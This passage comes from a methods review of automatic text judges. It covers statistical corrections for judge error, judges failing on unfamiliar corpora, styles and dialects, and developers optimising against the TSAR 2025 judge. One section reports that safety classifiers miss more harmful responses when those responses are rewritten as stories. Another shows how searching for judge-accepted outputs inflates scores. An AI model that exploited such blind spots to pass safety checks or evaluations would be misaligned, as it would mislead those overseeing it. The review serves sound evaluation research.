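Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, estimating how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and the methods used human labels for 10% of about 400 to 500 comparisons. Rogan-Gladen's 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which made them almost uninformative. PPI's were 35 to 44 points wide, and tuned PPI's were 27 to 30.

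The standard formula gives a width of about 24 to 26 points for the same 41 to 49 human labels alone. The judges were weak, with *J* between 0.14 and 0.46, so they could not have helped much. The slight loss may come from estimating *λ* and the variances from so few labels.

### Two results that seem to conflict

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than guessing, and they recommend the tuned version of PPI. Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan-Gladen because PPI becomes biased when the share of good texts differs between the calibration set and the texts under evaluation. Both are right because the methods use different information from the human labels.

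Rogan-Gladen uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates on good texts and on bad texts. The number of good texts in the calibration set affects the precision of the corrected estimate but not its expected value. PPI also assumes that the calibration set is a random sample of the system's output. This gives PPI useful information that Rogan-Gladen doesn't use if the assumption is true, but wrong information if it is false.

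Suppose an evaluator reuses labels from an earlier project in which only 30% of the stories were good. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the judge would have accepted 48% of them, so it was 18 points too generous. On the new stories, 60% of which are good, it is only 6 points too generous. The methods would give, on average:

| Method | Estimate (true rate 60%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 66% |
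| Rogan-Gladen | 60% |
| PPI | 48% |
| Tuned PPI | about 38% |
| Human labels alone | 30% |

Tuned PPI does worse than ordinary PPI because it gives more weight to the human labels, which come from the wrong set of stories. A less obvious case is a calibration set balanced on purpose, like the one with 100 good and 100 bad stories. Ordinary PPI would give an estimate of 56% from that set.

In their proof, Chen and colleagues assume that the human-labelled texts are a random sample of the set under evaluation, and they leave other cases to future work. Lee and colleagues allow the share of good texts to change but assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. These rates can change too. If most bad stories in the old project were two levels too hard, the judge probably caught them easily. If the new system's bad stories are only one level off, the judge's specificity might fall from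 0.70 to 0.55. It would then accept 72% of the new stories, and a correction based on the old specificity would estimate that 70% are good when the true share is 60%.

The best choice therefore depends on where the human labels come from. Tuned PPI is best if people can label a random sample of the system's own texts. If the only labels available come from other texts, Rogan-Gladen is better, provided there is reason to think the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both sets of texts.

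### Correcting a comparison between systems

When a judge's error rates differ between systems, a correction borrowed from one system can mislead about another. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, the judge's specificity was 0.70 on system one's texts and 0.55 on system two's. An evaluator might have human labels for system one only and apply them to both:

| | System one | System two | Lead of system one |
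|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| Judge alone | 66% | 67.5% | −1.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, system one's error rates | 60% | 62.5% | −2.5 |
| PPI, system one's correction | 60% | 61.5% | −1.5 |
| Either method, each system's own labels | 60% | 50% | +10 |

When both systems share one correction, PPI subtracts the same 6 points from each and leaves the false lead unchanged. Rogan-Gladen enlarges the lead because it divides every difference by *J*.

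Fiedler simulated comparisons in which one model was truly 5 points better and the judge was weak, with a *J* of 0.3 on the other model. As the gap in *J* between the two models grew to 0.3, the Rogan-Gladen estimate with shared error rates became more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true value less often. Tuned PPI, with labels from each model, stayed accurate. Fiedler also applied a shared correction to the exam questions on which two judges had ranked the better model below the worse one. The corrected comparison still ranked the models in the wrong order, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

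This weakens the main advantage of Rogan-Gladen, which is that it saves human labels, because the evaluator needs labels from every system to find out whether one calibration set can serve them all. Fiedler accepts reusing a calibration set across a particular set of models once such a check has shown that the judge's error rates are stable across them.

Even with labels for each system, a correction can make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their win rates on Chatbot Arena and counted how often the result matched the ranking from human votes exactly, over 100 random splits of the data:

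| Judge | Share of data used for calibration | Judge alone | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped with the first two judges, whose raw scores ranked the models in the wrong order. GPT-4.1's raw scores already ranked them mostly correctly, but some neighbouring models were only about 6 points apart, and a correction based on few labels added enough noise to make the ranking worse. With more calibration data, correction improved the ranking again.

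### A judge that never flags anything

Every correction of the Rogan-Gladen type starts from the number of items the judge flags, and a count of zero carries very little information. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders in Singapore. An automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as orders that the chatbot failed to place after the customer had confirmed them.

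If the "positive" result is now a defect, the measured rate is 0, and the formula gives

(0 + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which is zero when the specificity is 1 and negative when it is lower. An evaluator might try to use the gate's record from an earlier batch, where it had caught two of nine recurring problems, a sensitivity of about 0.22. The corrected rate would still be zero. A gate that never flags anything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so *J* is 0 and the true rate can't be recovered from its output. PPI does not break down in this case, but it simply returns the rate in the human-labelled sample.

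The cause was the way the company had connected its software. A language model read the conversations and noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220, but the gate did not use these notes. It failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The notes could have served as judge labels for a correction if someone had measured how often they were right.

A gate that flags a few cases is only slightly easier to correct when its sensitivity is low. Suppose it flags 10% of conversations as defective and catches one defect in five. If it has no false positives, the true rate is 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 50%. If its specificity is 0.95, the true rate is 0.05 ÷ 0.15 = 33%. Zhang and colleagues did not measure specificity, so they treat such figures as rough illustrations.

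### How many human labels can a judge save?

Better statistics cannot get around the limits of a mediocre judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for accept-or-reject labels, no unbiased method can do better than tuned PPI when the evaluator has a random sample of human labels and must learn the judge's errors from it. The most that the judge can do is to multiply the effective number of human labels by

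1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*²)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, *ρ*² is 0.385 at a true rate of 60%, so the factor is 1.63. Two hundred human labels plus any number of judgments are worth at most about 325 human labels. To replace nine human labels in ten, a judge would need a correlation of 0.95.

The judge's rate of agreement with people is a poor measure of this factor. If 95% of a system's texts are good, a judge that accepts every text agrees with people 95% of the time but does not reduce the number of human labels needed.

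Dorner and colleagues also prove that the factor is at most 2 whenever the judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. This condition usually holds when an older model judges a newer and better one. For example, if a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge grades 90% of its answers correctly, at least half of the human labels are still needed. In their experiments on exam questions and chatbot answers, the factor stayed below 2 even for many models weaker than the judge. With accept-or-reject labels, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B.

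The limit is higher when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when there is enough data to train a specialised evaluator. If the judge makes a fifth as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the upper limit rises from 2 to 10. This might apply to a trained CEFR judge, because recognising an A2 text may be easier than writing one. However, the TSAR judge's agreement with teachers was too low to suggest savings that large.

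Judges that output probabilities can save somewhat more ground-truth labels than judges that output only labels. When Dorner and colleagues used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each answer, the savings rose for every model they evaluated. Trained classifiers already produce such probabilities, and PPI can average them in place of the judge's labels.

These limits apply to unbiased methods. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a little bias in return for less variance. They use *maximum likelihood* to estimate the true rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate together, choosing the combination that makes the observed human and judge labels most probable. With few human labels, this can produce implausible error rates, so they first use the human labels to calculate a range for each error rate and allow only values within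 it. The range narrows as human labels accumulate.

The first version of the correction, which treats all texts alike, reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that do the same. A second version groups the texts by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. It reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, which is equivalent to having only about 1.4 times as many human labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

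### Regressions that use judged labels

Researchers often want to know what a judged property depends on, such as whether longer stories are more likely to miss their target level. To find out, they enter the judge's labels into a *regression*, a statistical model that estimates how an outcome changes with several other variables. Correcting the property's overall rate does not correct these estimates.

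According to TeBlunthuis and colleagues, when a linear regression has one predictor and the judge's errors are random, those errors can only make the effect look smaller, but this isn't true in general. Many researchers believe it is, and so conclude that any effect they find must be real. Suppose difficult texts reduce comprehension and long texts tend to be difficult. If a judge measures difficulty imperfectly, the regression will attribute part of difficulty's effect to length, and length may seem to matter when it doesn't. Errors that depend on other variables in the model can distort the results in any direction.

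Perspective's labels produced the doubtful link between likes and toxicity described in the first section. When toxicity was one of the predictors, they also obscured a direct link between likes and the disclosure of racial or ethnic identity.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies published between 2013 and 2021 that used trained text classifiers. Of these, 85% reported a measure such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for the classifier's errors.

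Their own correction, *maximum likelihood adjustment*, adds a model of the judge's errors to the regression. It uses the human label for comments that have one. For any other comment, it includes both possibilities, toxic and not toxic, and weights each by its probability and by how probable Perspective's label would be if that possibility were true, given the comment's other features. The error model can therefore allow for more false alarms on comments that disclose the writer's identity.

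They compared maximum likelihood adjustment with three existing methods in simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 texts, 100 to 400 human labels and classifiers that were right only 72% to 74% of the time. In one simulation, where the judged property was a predictor and the judge's errors depended on the outcome, uncorrected labels gave an effect with the wrong sign. Maximum likelihood adjustment was the only method that approached the right answer in all four simulated situations. *Multiple imputation*, which fills in the missing human labels many times with plausible values and pools the results, worked when the judged property was a predictor but not when it was the outcome.

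The adjustment requires correct human labels and an error model that includes the variables on which the judge's errors depend. With few human labels, its confidence intervals were sometimes inaccurate. When the judged property was the outcome and the judge's errors were systematic, the adjustment gave much more precise estimates than the human labels alone only in large datasets.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore advise researchers to analyse the human labels first, since these may be enough to answer the question. If they aren't, researchers can use the same labels to check whether the judge's errors are related to other variables in the regression, and then to correct those errors. They also recommend publishing the uncorrected results next to the corrected ones.

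## On what kinds of text do trained judges fail?

A correction for a judge's errors works only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on new texts as on the labelled ones. The kinds of errors often change after a *distribution shift*, when the texts evaluators give the judge differ from those they used to train or check it.

A classifier has learned a *shortcut* if it relies on a feature that correlates with the label in its training texts but is not part of the construct. Suppose a CEFR judge labels a text A2 if its sentences are short and B1 otherwise. In its training data, 95% of the A2 texts and 10% of the B1 texts have short sentences, so its accuracy on equal numbers of each is 92.5%. A language model then uses short sentences in 95% of its A2 texts and 70% of its B1 texts. The judge's accuracy on equal numbers of these texts is only 62.5%, but a test on new texts from the original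 source would still give 92.5%.

A shortcut learned in training can also be missing from the new texts. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes entries to a text analysis competition in which one task was to tell AI-written solutions from human ones. All the training texts were about mathematics, but 84% of the test texts were about other subjects, mostly business. The phrase "Final Answer:", which one AI model used habitually, was among the strongest signs of AI authorship in the training texts but appeared in none of the test texts.

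A second task was to decide whether an AI's written reasoning was safe. The training texts were in one language and typically 8,000 to 12,000 characters long, while the test texts covered more than 15 languages and averaged 424 characters. A fine-tuned encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, had a macro-F1 of 0.834 in validation and 0.448 on the test set. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies fell from 0.793 to 0.500, so choosing between the two by validation score would have meant picking the one that did worse on the test set. Condrey's final entry reached 0.66, mainly by prompting a model to judge whether the request was harmful and searching the response for refusal phrases in 22 languages.

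Before paying for labels, an evaluator can count how often the features a judge relies on occur in the new texts. This count identifies features that can't help because they never occur, but it doesn't show whether the others still separate the labels. In the first task, Condrey added vocabulary measures that can be calculated for any text, such as the share of words used only once. These measures raised the validation score by 0.172 but the test score by only 0.009.

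### An unfamiliar corpus

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* examines the problem for CEFR levels, using 6,049 learner essays from nine corpora in seven languages. The researchers trained small classifiers on language models' internal representations. The average quadratic weighted kappa was 0.587 when the test essays came from the same nine corpora as the training essays, but 0.379, about a third lower, when the researchers tested on a corpus they had left out of training.

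In these data, an essay's corpus partly predicts its level. One English corpus has 488 essays on a single topic, and only one of them is below B1. The Italian corpus has 806 essays, and only two are above B1. A program that recognised the corpus and gave each essay that corpus's average level, rounded to a whole level, would have a kappa of about 0.23 without assessing anyone's language, but this method would not work on an unseen corpus.

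Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. Kappa is lower when the true levels lie close together, as they do in several of the single corpora. The corpora also define levels differently. In one, the label is the level of the course the learner attended, and in another, it comes from 37 people who ranked essays in pairs. A judge that applied one standard perfectly would still appear to make mistakes on the other. The same difficulties affected a baseline that used only the length of essays, sentences and words, and its kappa fell from 0.446 to 0.336. The other classifiers' lead over this baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so most of what they had learned beyond length did not carry over.

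The TSAR judge is a different kind of classifier and rates texts rather than learners, but its test documents also came from corpora used in its training. Testing it on a corpus left out of training would have given a more realistic estimate of its accuracy on the competition's texts.

One remedy is broader training data. *CEFR-Annotated WordNet* (2025) compares classifiers that assign CEFR levels to words in context. Those trained on dictionary and learner examples did well on other examples from the same source, but their predictions correlated very weakly with a separate set of complexity ratings. Classifiers trained on a corpus with many genres had correlations of about 0.54. The paper credits both the range of genres and the quality of the new labels, so the gain from breadth alone is unclear.

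### Subjects and registers in translation

Trained translation metrics also do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) found that the metric COMET agreed less with human ratings on biomedical texts than on the kinds of text it was trained on. Adding human-rated biomedical translations to its training data greatly improved it, which shows that this type of model can learn to judge such texts.

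Trained judges also have trouble with informal language. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) compared XCOMET with a prompted judge on translations made with instructions about audience and purpose. The two disagreed in 21% to 50% of cases on conversations and social media posts, but in only about 10% on more formal texts. Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, but when the researchers read examples, they found that XCOMET gave lower scores to some translations that were better but more informal. Many of the reference translations were rather formal, so the references may be part of the problem.

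*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) reports that COMET's scores hid some catastrophic failures in translations of ancient Greek medical texts. The scores covered a narrower range than the quality experts saw, and an average of such scores can look reassuring even when a few translations are useless. The paper recommends using automatic scores at most to select translations for expert review, but a metric that hides the worst failures is of limited use even for that.

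Some of the drop in judges' agreement with people on unfamiliar text comes from the human labels. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between human annotators also varies substantially with the subject and language pair. When a judge agrees less with people on a new domain, evaluators should therefore check how well people agree with one another there before attributing the drop to the judge.

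### The same content in another style

To isolate the effect of style, researchers can change how a text is written and keep its content. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 model responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news and as stories. A person then labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels, and agreed with those labels in 99% to 100% of cases. Four judges trained to detect harmful responses were less consistent. The table shows the share of harmful responses that each judge missed, with its false alarms on the harmless ones in brackets:

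| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% (22%) | 14% (16%) | 24% (20%) | 36% (14%) |
| ShieldGemma | 50% (10%) | 48% (10%) | 52% (8%) | 70% (4%) |
| WildGuard | 2% (12%) | 2% (10%) | 2% (10%) | 12% (6%) |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% (12%) | 2% (12%) | 4% (16%) | 2% (18%) |

When the responses were rewritten as stories, the miss rate rose by 24 percentage points for HarmBench, 20 for ShieldGemma and 10 for WildGuard. WildGuard's rise amounts to only five of the 50 harmful responses. Bullet points improved every judge's accuracy, but only by one or two responses in 100, which could easily be chance.

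The three judges that missed more harmful responses also produced fewer false alarms, so the narrative style made them more likely to label any response harmless. On this sample, HarmBench would label 55% of the original responses and 39% of the stories harmful, when the true figure is 50% for both. A system that tends to write in a narrative style could therefore look safer than one that gives the same information in plain prose. LLaMA Guard became slightly more likely to label responses harmful.

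Because people's labels hardly changed, an evaluator can reuse the labels in an existing calibration set for several styles. The evaluator can rewrite the texts in each style, have a person check a sample for changes in meaning, and measure the effect on the judge's error rates. This takes much less work than labelling a new set, but it covers only the styles that the evaluator thinks of.

### Texts from another model

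A judge that works on one model's responses may fail on another's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels of responses from four open models. In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, many judges' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. On responses to one set of unmodified requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

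These figures describe hard cases. To save labelling costs, the researchers had people label only responses that another trained judge had flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which judges usually classify correctly, and kept the harmless responses that this judge had misclassified. Accuracy would probably be much higher on an ordinary mix of responses. Some of the figures may also rest on only about 100 responses, which would give a margin of error of about ten points. People labelled a response harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if its content was wrong or useless, which may not match the definition each judge had learned.

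The judges failed on stories partly because they generally tended to call responses harmless, which an evaluator could reduce by lowering the score at which a judge raises a flag. Changing this threshold would hardly have helped on the responses from Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers calculated the chance that one judge, JailJudge, would give a random harmful response a higher score than a random harmless one. It ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on how they had prompted Llama, and guessing would give 50%.

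The remedy is to check the judge on every new source, which also guards against the unequal errors that distort rankings. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), a study of systems that make toxic text polite in nine languages, does this by placing all the outputs of any one system in either the training set or the test set. The fine-tuned judges' scores therefore measure their accuracy on systems absent from their training data. With a random split, outputs of the same system would appear in both sets, and a judge could score higher because it had learned patterns specific to that system.

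### A different task

Some developers fine-tune an open language model as a general judge of chatbot answers because it is cheaper and more private than a large commercial model. Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four such judges on one another's test sets. The table compares a 2023 version of GPT-4 with three of these judges, all trained to choose the better of two answers. None of the three was trained for MT-Bench, which consists of conversations with several turns.

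| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 48.7% |
| PandaLM | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 55.2% |
| Auto-J | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 66.9% |

On their own tests, three of the judges came within 2 to 7 points of GPT-4, but on MT-Bench they were 12 to 18 points behind. The fourth, Prometheus, had learned to grade single answers. It beat GPT-4 on its own test, where its grades correlated with the reference grades at 0.86, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. But it chose the right answer in only 24.6% of JudgeLM's pairs, or 54.2% when it graded twice. GPT-4 had supplied the reference labels for both Prometheus's and JudgeLM's tests, so strong results there partly reflect how well a judge imitates GPT-4. On the two tests with human labels, GPT-4 beat all four judges.

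Auto-J did better than PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. Auto-J was trained on a wider mix of human preferences, which again suggests that broad training data helps, but it is also nearly twice as large, which may explain some of the difference.

Another test used pairs in which the wrong answer looked better, for example because it was longer or more fluent. On four sets of such pairs, the fine-tuned judges chose the right answer only 17% to 47% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 64% to 77% of the time. The fine-tuned judges did worse than the 50% expected from guessing because they relied on surface quality, which usually goes with a good answer but here went with the wrong one.

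Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a general model into a "task-specific classifier". As evidence, they compare a 7-billion-parameter model with an encoder about 20 times smaller that was trained on the same data. On JudgeLM's test, the large model was right 82.4% of the time and the encoder 81.3%. The two models also agreed with each other much more than with GPT-4. The encoder did much worse only on Auto-J's data, possibly because many of those texts were too long for it.

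When Huang and colleagues changed the prompts for Auto-J and Prometheus to ask specifically about factual errors or toxicity, the results were about the same as with the original, general prompt. An evaluator who needs a judge for a new property should therefore train one on labels for that property or use a prompted model, and check its judgments against human ones.

### Swear words and dialect

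Toxicity classifiers provide the oldest evidence of shortcuts. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) wrote 250 short sentences to expose weaknesses in Perspective. Perspective scored "It's so freaking crazy that he surfed a 40-foot wave" at 0.67 and "We don't admit people from your race in this forum" at only 0.36. It also flagged all 18 harmless sentences that contained swear words. Its F1 on the whole set was 0.08, but the researchers had kept many of the toxic sentences because Perspective scored them low, so this figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. They also labelled the sentences themselves. On 1,000 randomly chosen items from another hate speech test, Perspective's F1 was 0.48.

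A classifier that relies on particular words will treat dialects differently. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on a widely used set of 25,000 labelled tweets. It classified 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, but only 9.0% of those in English typical of white Americans. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on African American English (94.3% versus 87.5%), probably because annotators had labelled most of those tweets offensive. Someone comparing only the accuracy for each group would have concluded that the classifier worked better for African American English.

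The labels were part of the problem. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the share of African American English tweets that the annotators considered offensive to someone fell from 42.5% to 33.1%. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of such evidence, cites a later study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If labels are biased in this way, collecting more of them won't remove the bias, and a test against the same labels will count some false alarms as correct.

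Later classifiers have similar problems. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used open model, gave texts in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as texts in standard American English. An average like this could partly reflect differences in what people wrote. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, controlled for content by having GPT-5.4 translate 4,616 prompts for image generators into five dialects. They then ran several safety filters on them, including NSFW-T, a small trained classifier, and OpenAI's moderation service:

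| Variety of English | Harmless prompts that NSFW-T flagged | Harmful prompts that OpenAI's service caught |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

Dialect raised one filter's false alarms and lowered the other's detection rate, so no single adjustment would suit both. Kim and colleagues also tested whether the filters react to any unfamiliar text. They added random typos to the standard prompts until the altered prompts differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, by a numerical measure of similarity. The typos changed NSFW-T's false alarms by less than half a point, so the cause seems to be specific features of the dialects.

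Reward models, the trained judges that developers use to score responses while training a chatbot, can have the same weakness. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 of them on pairs of responses where one was known to be better. When the pairs were automatically translated into African American English, the models picked the better response 4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

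How researchers produce the dialect texts can change the result. When Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models, all of them scored the standard version higher than its automatic translation into African American English. On pairs written by people, six models scored the standard version clearly higher, and nine scored the African American version clearly higher. This comparison is less certain because those texts had to be scored without a prompt. Still, the lower scores for the translations may partly reflect unnatural wording. The same could be true of the results for the filters that Kim and colleagues tested, since no native speakers checked the prompts.

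Kim and colleagues also tried to fix this by including dialect texts in the training data. A small classifier trained only on standard American English had an average accuracy of 95%, but only 68% on its worst combination of dialect and label. When they trained it on the same number of texts, divided equally among the six varieties, the worst result rose to 99.95%. Even a training set with only 1% dialect texts removed nearly all of the gap. Real dialect texts would probably be harder, since the same language model had translated both the training and test prompts. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from two different collections, so the classifier may have learned to tell the collections apart.

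### Several judges and abstention

Another remedy is to combine judges. In Condrey's task of recognising AI-written solutions, the best system used the label of two Claude models when they agreed and that of a trained classifier when they didn't. Its macro-F1 was 0.85, compared with 0.69 for the trained classifier alone. Condrey gives no score for either Claude model alone, so some of the gain may come from using stronger models rather than from their agreement. The remaining errors included short texts that both Claude models wrongly attributed to AI.

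Safety judges share errors too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found topics on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When only one of the other three judges had labelled a response correctly, the fourth was right 34% to 45% of the time, below its average on the whole sample.

An evaluator can also let a judge *abstain*, or give no label, when its answer is likely to be wrong. Usually the judge abstains when the highest probability it assigns to any label is below some threshold. This depends on good calibration, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which safety judges were overconfident, with worse calibration on responses from unfamiliar models. A judge may therefore label texts on which it should abstain.

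Another option is to leave out whole topics that judges handle badly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* kept only the 41 types of request on which judges did best, which raised average accuracy from 57% to 70%. But it chose these types using the judges' accuracy on the same data, so the gain may be smaller on new responses. The shorter test may also leave out some of the most serious harms.

Dropping the texts on which a judge abstains can bias the result even if every remaining label is correct. Suppose 600 of a system's 1,000 stories meet their target level, and the judge abstains on 10% of those stories and 40% of the others. That leaves 540 successes and 240 failures, a success rate of 69% instead of 60%. People should label the texts on which the judge abstains, or at least a random sample of them, and the evaluator should count those labels in the total. If the judge abstains much more often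 on one system's texts than on another's, the evaluator also has reason to check the judge's labels on the rest of the first system's texts.

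## What happens when systems are tuned to the judge?

Judges can also fail because developers search for texts that score well. Anyone who can run the judge can generate many versions of a text and keep one that it accepts. This search finds texts that the judge accepts by mistake as well as texts that it accepts correctly.

The TSAR 2025 competition is a good example because participants could run the organisers' judge on their own texts. Alva-Manchego and colleagues received 48 submissions from 20 teams, each allowed up to three. Three of the submissions had an RMSE of 0.000, meaning that the judge placed all 200 texts in each at the target level. The teachers' own simplifications had an RMSE of about 0.6.

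Another ten submissions had an RMSE between 0.122 and 0.265, and the next best had 0.510. If every miss was one level, an RMSE of 0.265 means 14 missed texts and 0.510 means 52. Of the 13 submissions at 0.265 or lower, 11 came from four teams that used the organisers' judge to choose or revise their texts. The other two came from the Uniandes team. In its abstract in *Proceedings of the Fourth Workshop on Text Simplification, Accessibility and Readability* (Shardlow, Alva-Manchego and colleagues, 2025), that team reports revising its texts with "pretrained evaluation models" but does not name them.

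*HIT-YOU at TSAR 2025 Shared Task* (Shimada, Bian and colleagues, 2025) reports that, without the judge, four language models, each with its best prompt, had an RMSE between 0.50 and 0.63, about the same as the teachers. The team then used these models to generate 48 versions of each text, discarded those that the judge placed at the wrong level, and had GPT-5 choose among the rest. The RMSE fell to 0.158, or about 5 misses in 200.

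The winning team, EhiMeNLP, searched more widely. *EhiMeNLP at TSAR 2025 Shared Task* (Miyata, Horiguchi and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of prompt, one of which repeatedly asked for a slightly simpler version of the text, so that the candidates ranged from hard to easy. The team kept the candidates closest to the target level and submitted the one most similar in meaning to the original. The organisers report up to 120 candidates per text, but the team's description (six model configurations, four prompts and 20 runs of each combination) implies 480. The team used the official evaluation script for both selection steps, so it selected directly on two of the three scores that decided the ranking.

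UoL-UPF achieved the other two perfect scores. *UoL-UPF at TSAR 2025 Shared Task* (Hayakawa, Khallaf and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that also filtered their candidates with the organisers' judge. One of them needed only 80 candidates per text, all from fairly small models. Another UoL-UPF system, which did not filter with this judge, had an unofficial RMSE of 0.693.

Alva-Manchego and colleagues conclude that systems are beginning to saturate the automatic measures, so further progress may no longer show in the scores. The three perfect scores cover 600 texts, but no experts checked the submitted texts, so nobody knows how many of those 600 a teacher would also have placed at the target level.

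### Why selection magnifies a judge's errors

Suppose that 20% of a system's candidates truly meet their target level, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 180 of the 200 good ones and 240 of the 800 bad ones, so 57% of the 420 accepted candidates miss their target. If the developers submit one accepted candidate for each input, chosen at random, 43% of the submitted texts meet their target, but the judge classifies 100% of them as meeting it.

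In general, if *p* is the share of good candidates, the share of accepted candidates that are good is

*p* × sensitivity ÷ [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

| Good candidates | Judge's rate before selection | True rate after selection | Judge's rate after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 43% | 100% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| 80% | 78% | 92% | 100% |

In the first row, selection more than doubles the true success rate. It also increases the judge's overstatement from 22 percentage points to 57.

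A judge that mislabels a third of the texts can still give a perfect score, because a perfect score requires only that it accept at least one candidate for every input. Suppose it accepted just 10% of candidates. If the candidates were independent, the chance that it would reject all 80 for an input would be 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600, and the chance that it would accept at least one for each of the 200 inputs would be about 96%. Real candidates for the same input resemble one another, which lowers the chance, but Hayakawa and colleagues report that at least one candidate almost always matched the target.

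The usual corrections also fail after selection. With the judge's original error rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula would turn the measured 100% into 117%. The judge accepts every selected text, good or bad, so its specificity on those texts is 0 and its labels contain no information. An evaluator who has the whole pool of candidates can still correct the estimate. The judge accepted 42% of the pool, which Rogan-Gladen corrects to 20%, and the formula above then gives 43% for the selected texts.

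That calculation assumes a random choice among the accepted candidates, but the winning team chose the one closest to the original. A text that keeps most of a difficult original is probably harder than the other accepted candidates, so this rule may favour texts that the judge accepted by mistake. Hayakawa and colleagues tried a similar rule on their A2 texts. It produced texts that were more similar to the original than those from their own method (0.896 versus 0.836) but less similar to the teacher's version (0.814 versus 0.840).

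When developers submit whichever text the judge scores highest, that score tends to overstate the text's quality, and the overstatement grows with the number of candidates. Suppose each score is the text's true quality plus a random error, and both are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The top scorer among 100 candidates will on average be 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical candidate, and its score will overstate its quality by another 1.8 standard deviations.

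### Selecting, revising and training

Developers can use a judge in three ways. Selection leaves the model unchanged and can only return texts that it already writes. In revision, the developers tell the model what the judge decided and ask for another attempt. When they train on the judge's score, they change the model itself, so its later texts can reflect the judge's errors even when nobody is running the judge. TSAR teams tried all three:

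| Submission | Use of the organisers' judge | RMSE | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| EhiMeNLP, run 1 | Selection | 0.000 | 0.902 |
| UoL-UPF, run 3 | Selection | 0.000 | 0.856 |
| HIT-YOU, GPT-5 ensemble | Selection | 0.158 | 0.852 |
| HIT-YOU, self-refinement | Revision | 0.245 | 0.822 |
| Archaeology, Claude Sonnet 4 | Revision | 0.122 | 0.779 |
| Archaeology, Llama 3.1 8B | Revision | 0.265 | 0.782 |
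| Archaeology, Llama 3.2 1B | Revision, after training on revised texts | 0.212 | 0.706 |
| SQUREL, run 1 | Training reward | 0.718 | 0.821 |
| SQUREL, run 2 | Training reward | 0.632 | 0.779 |

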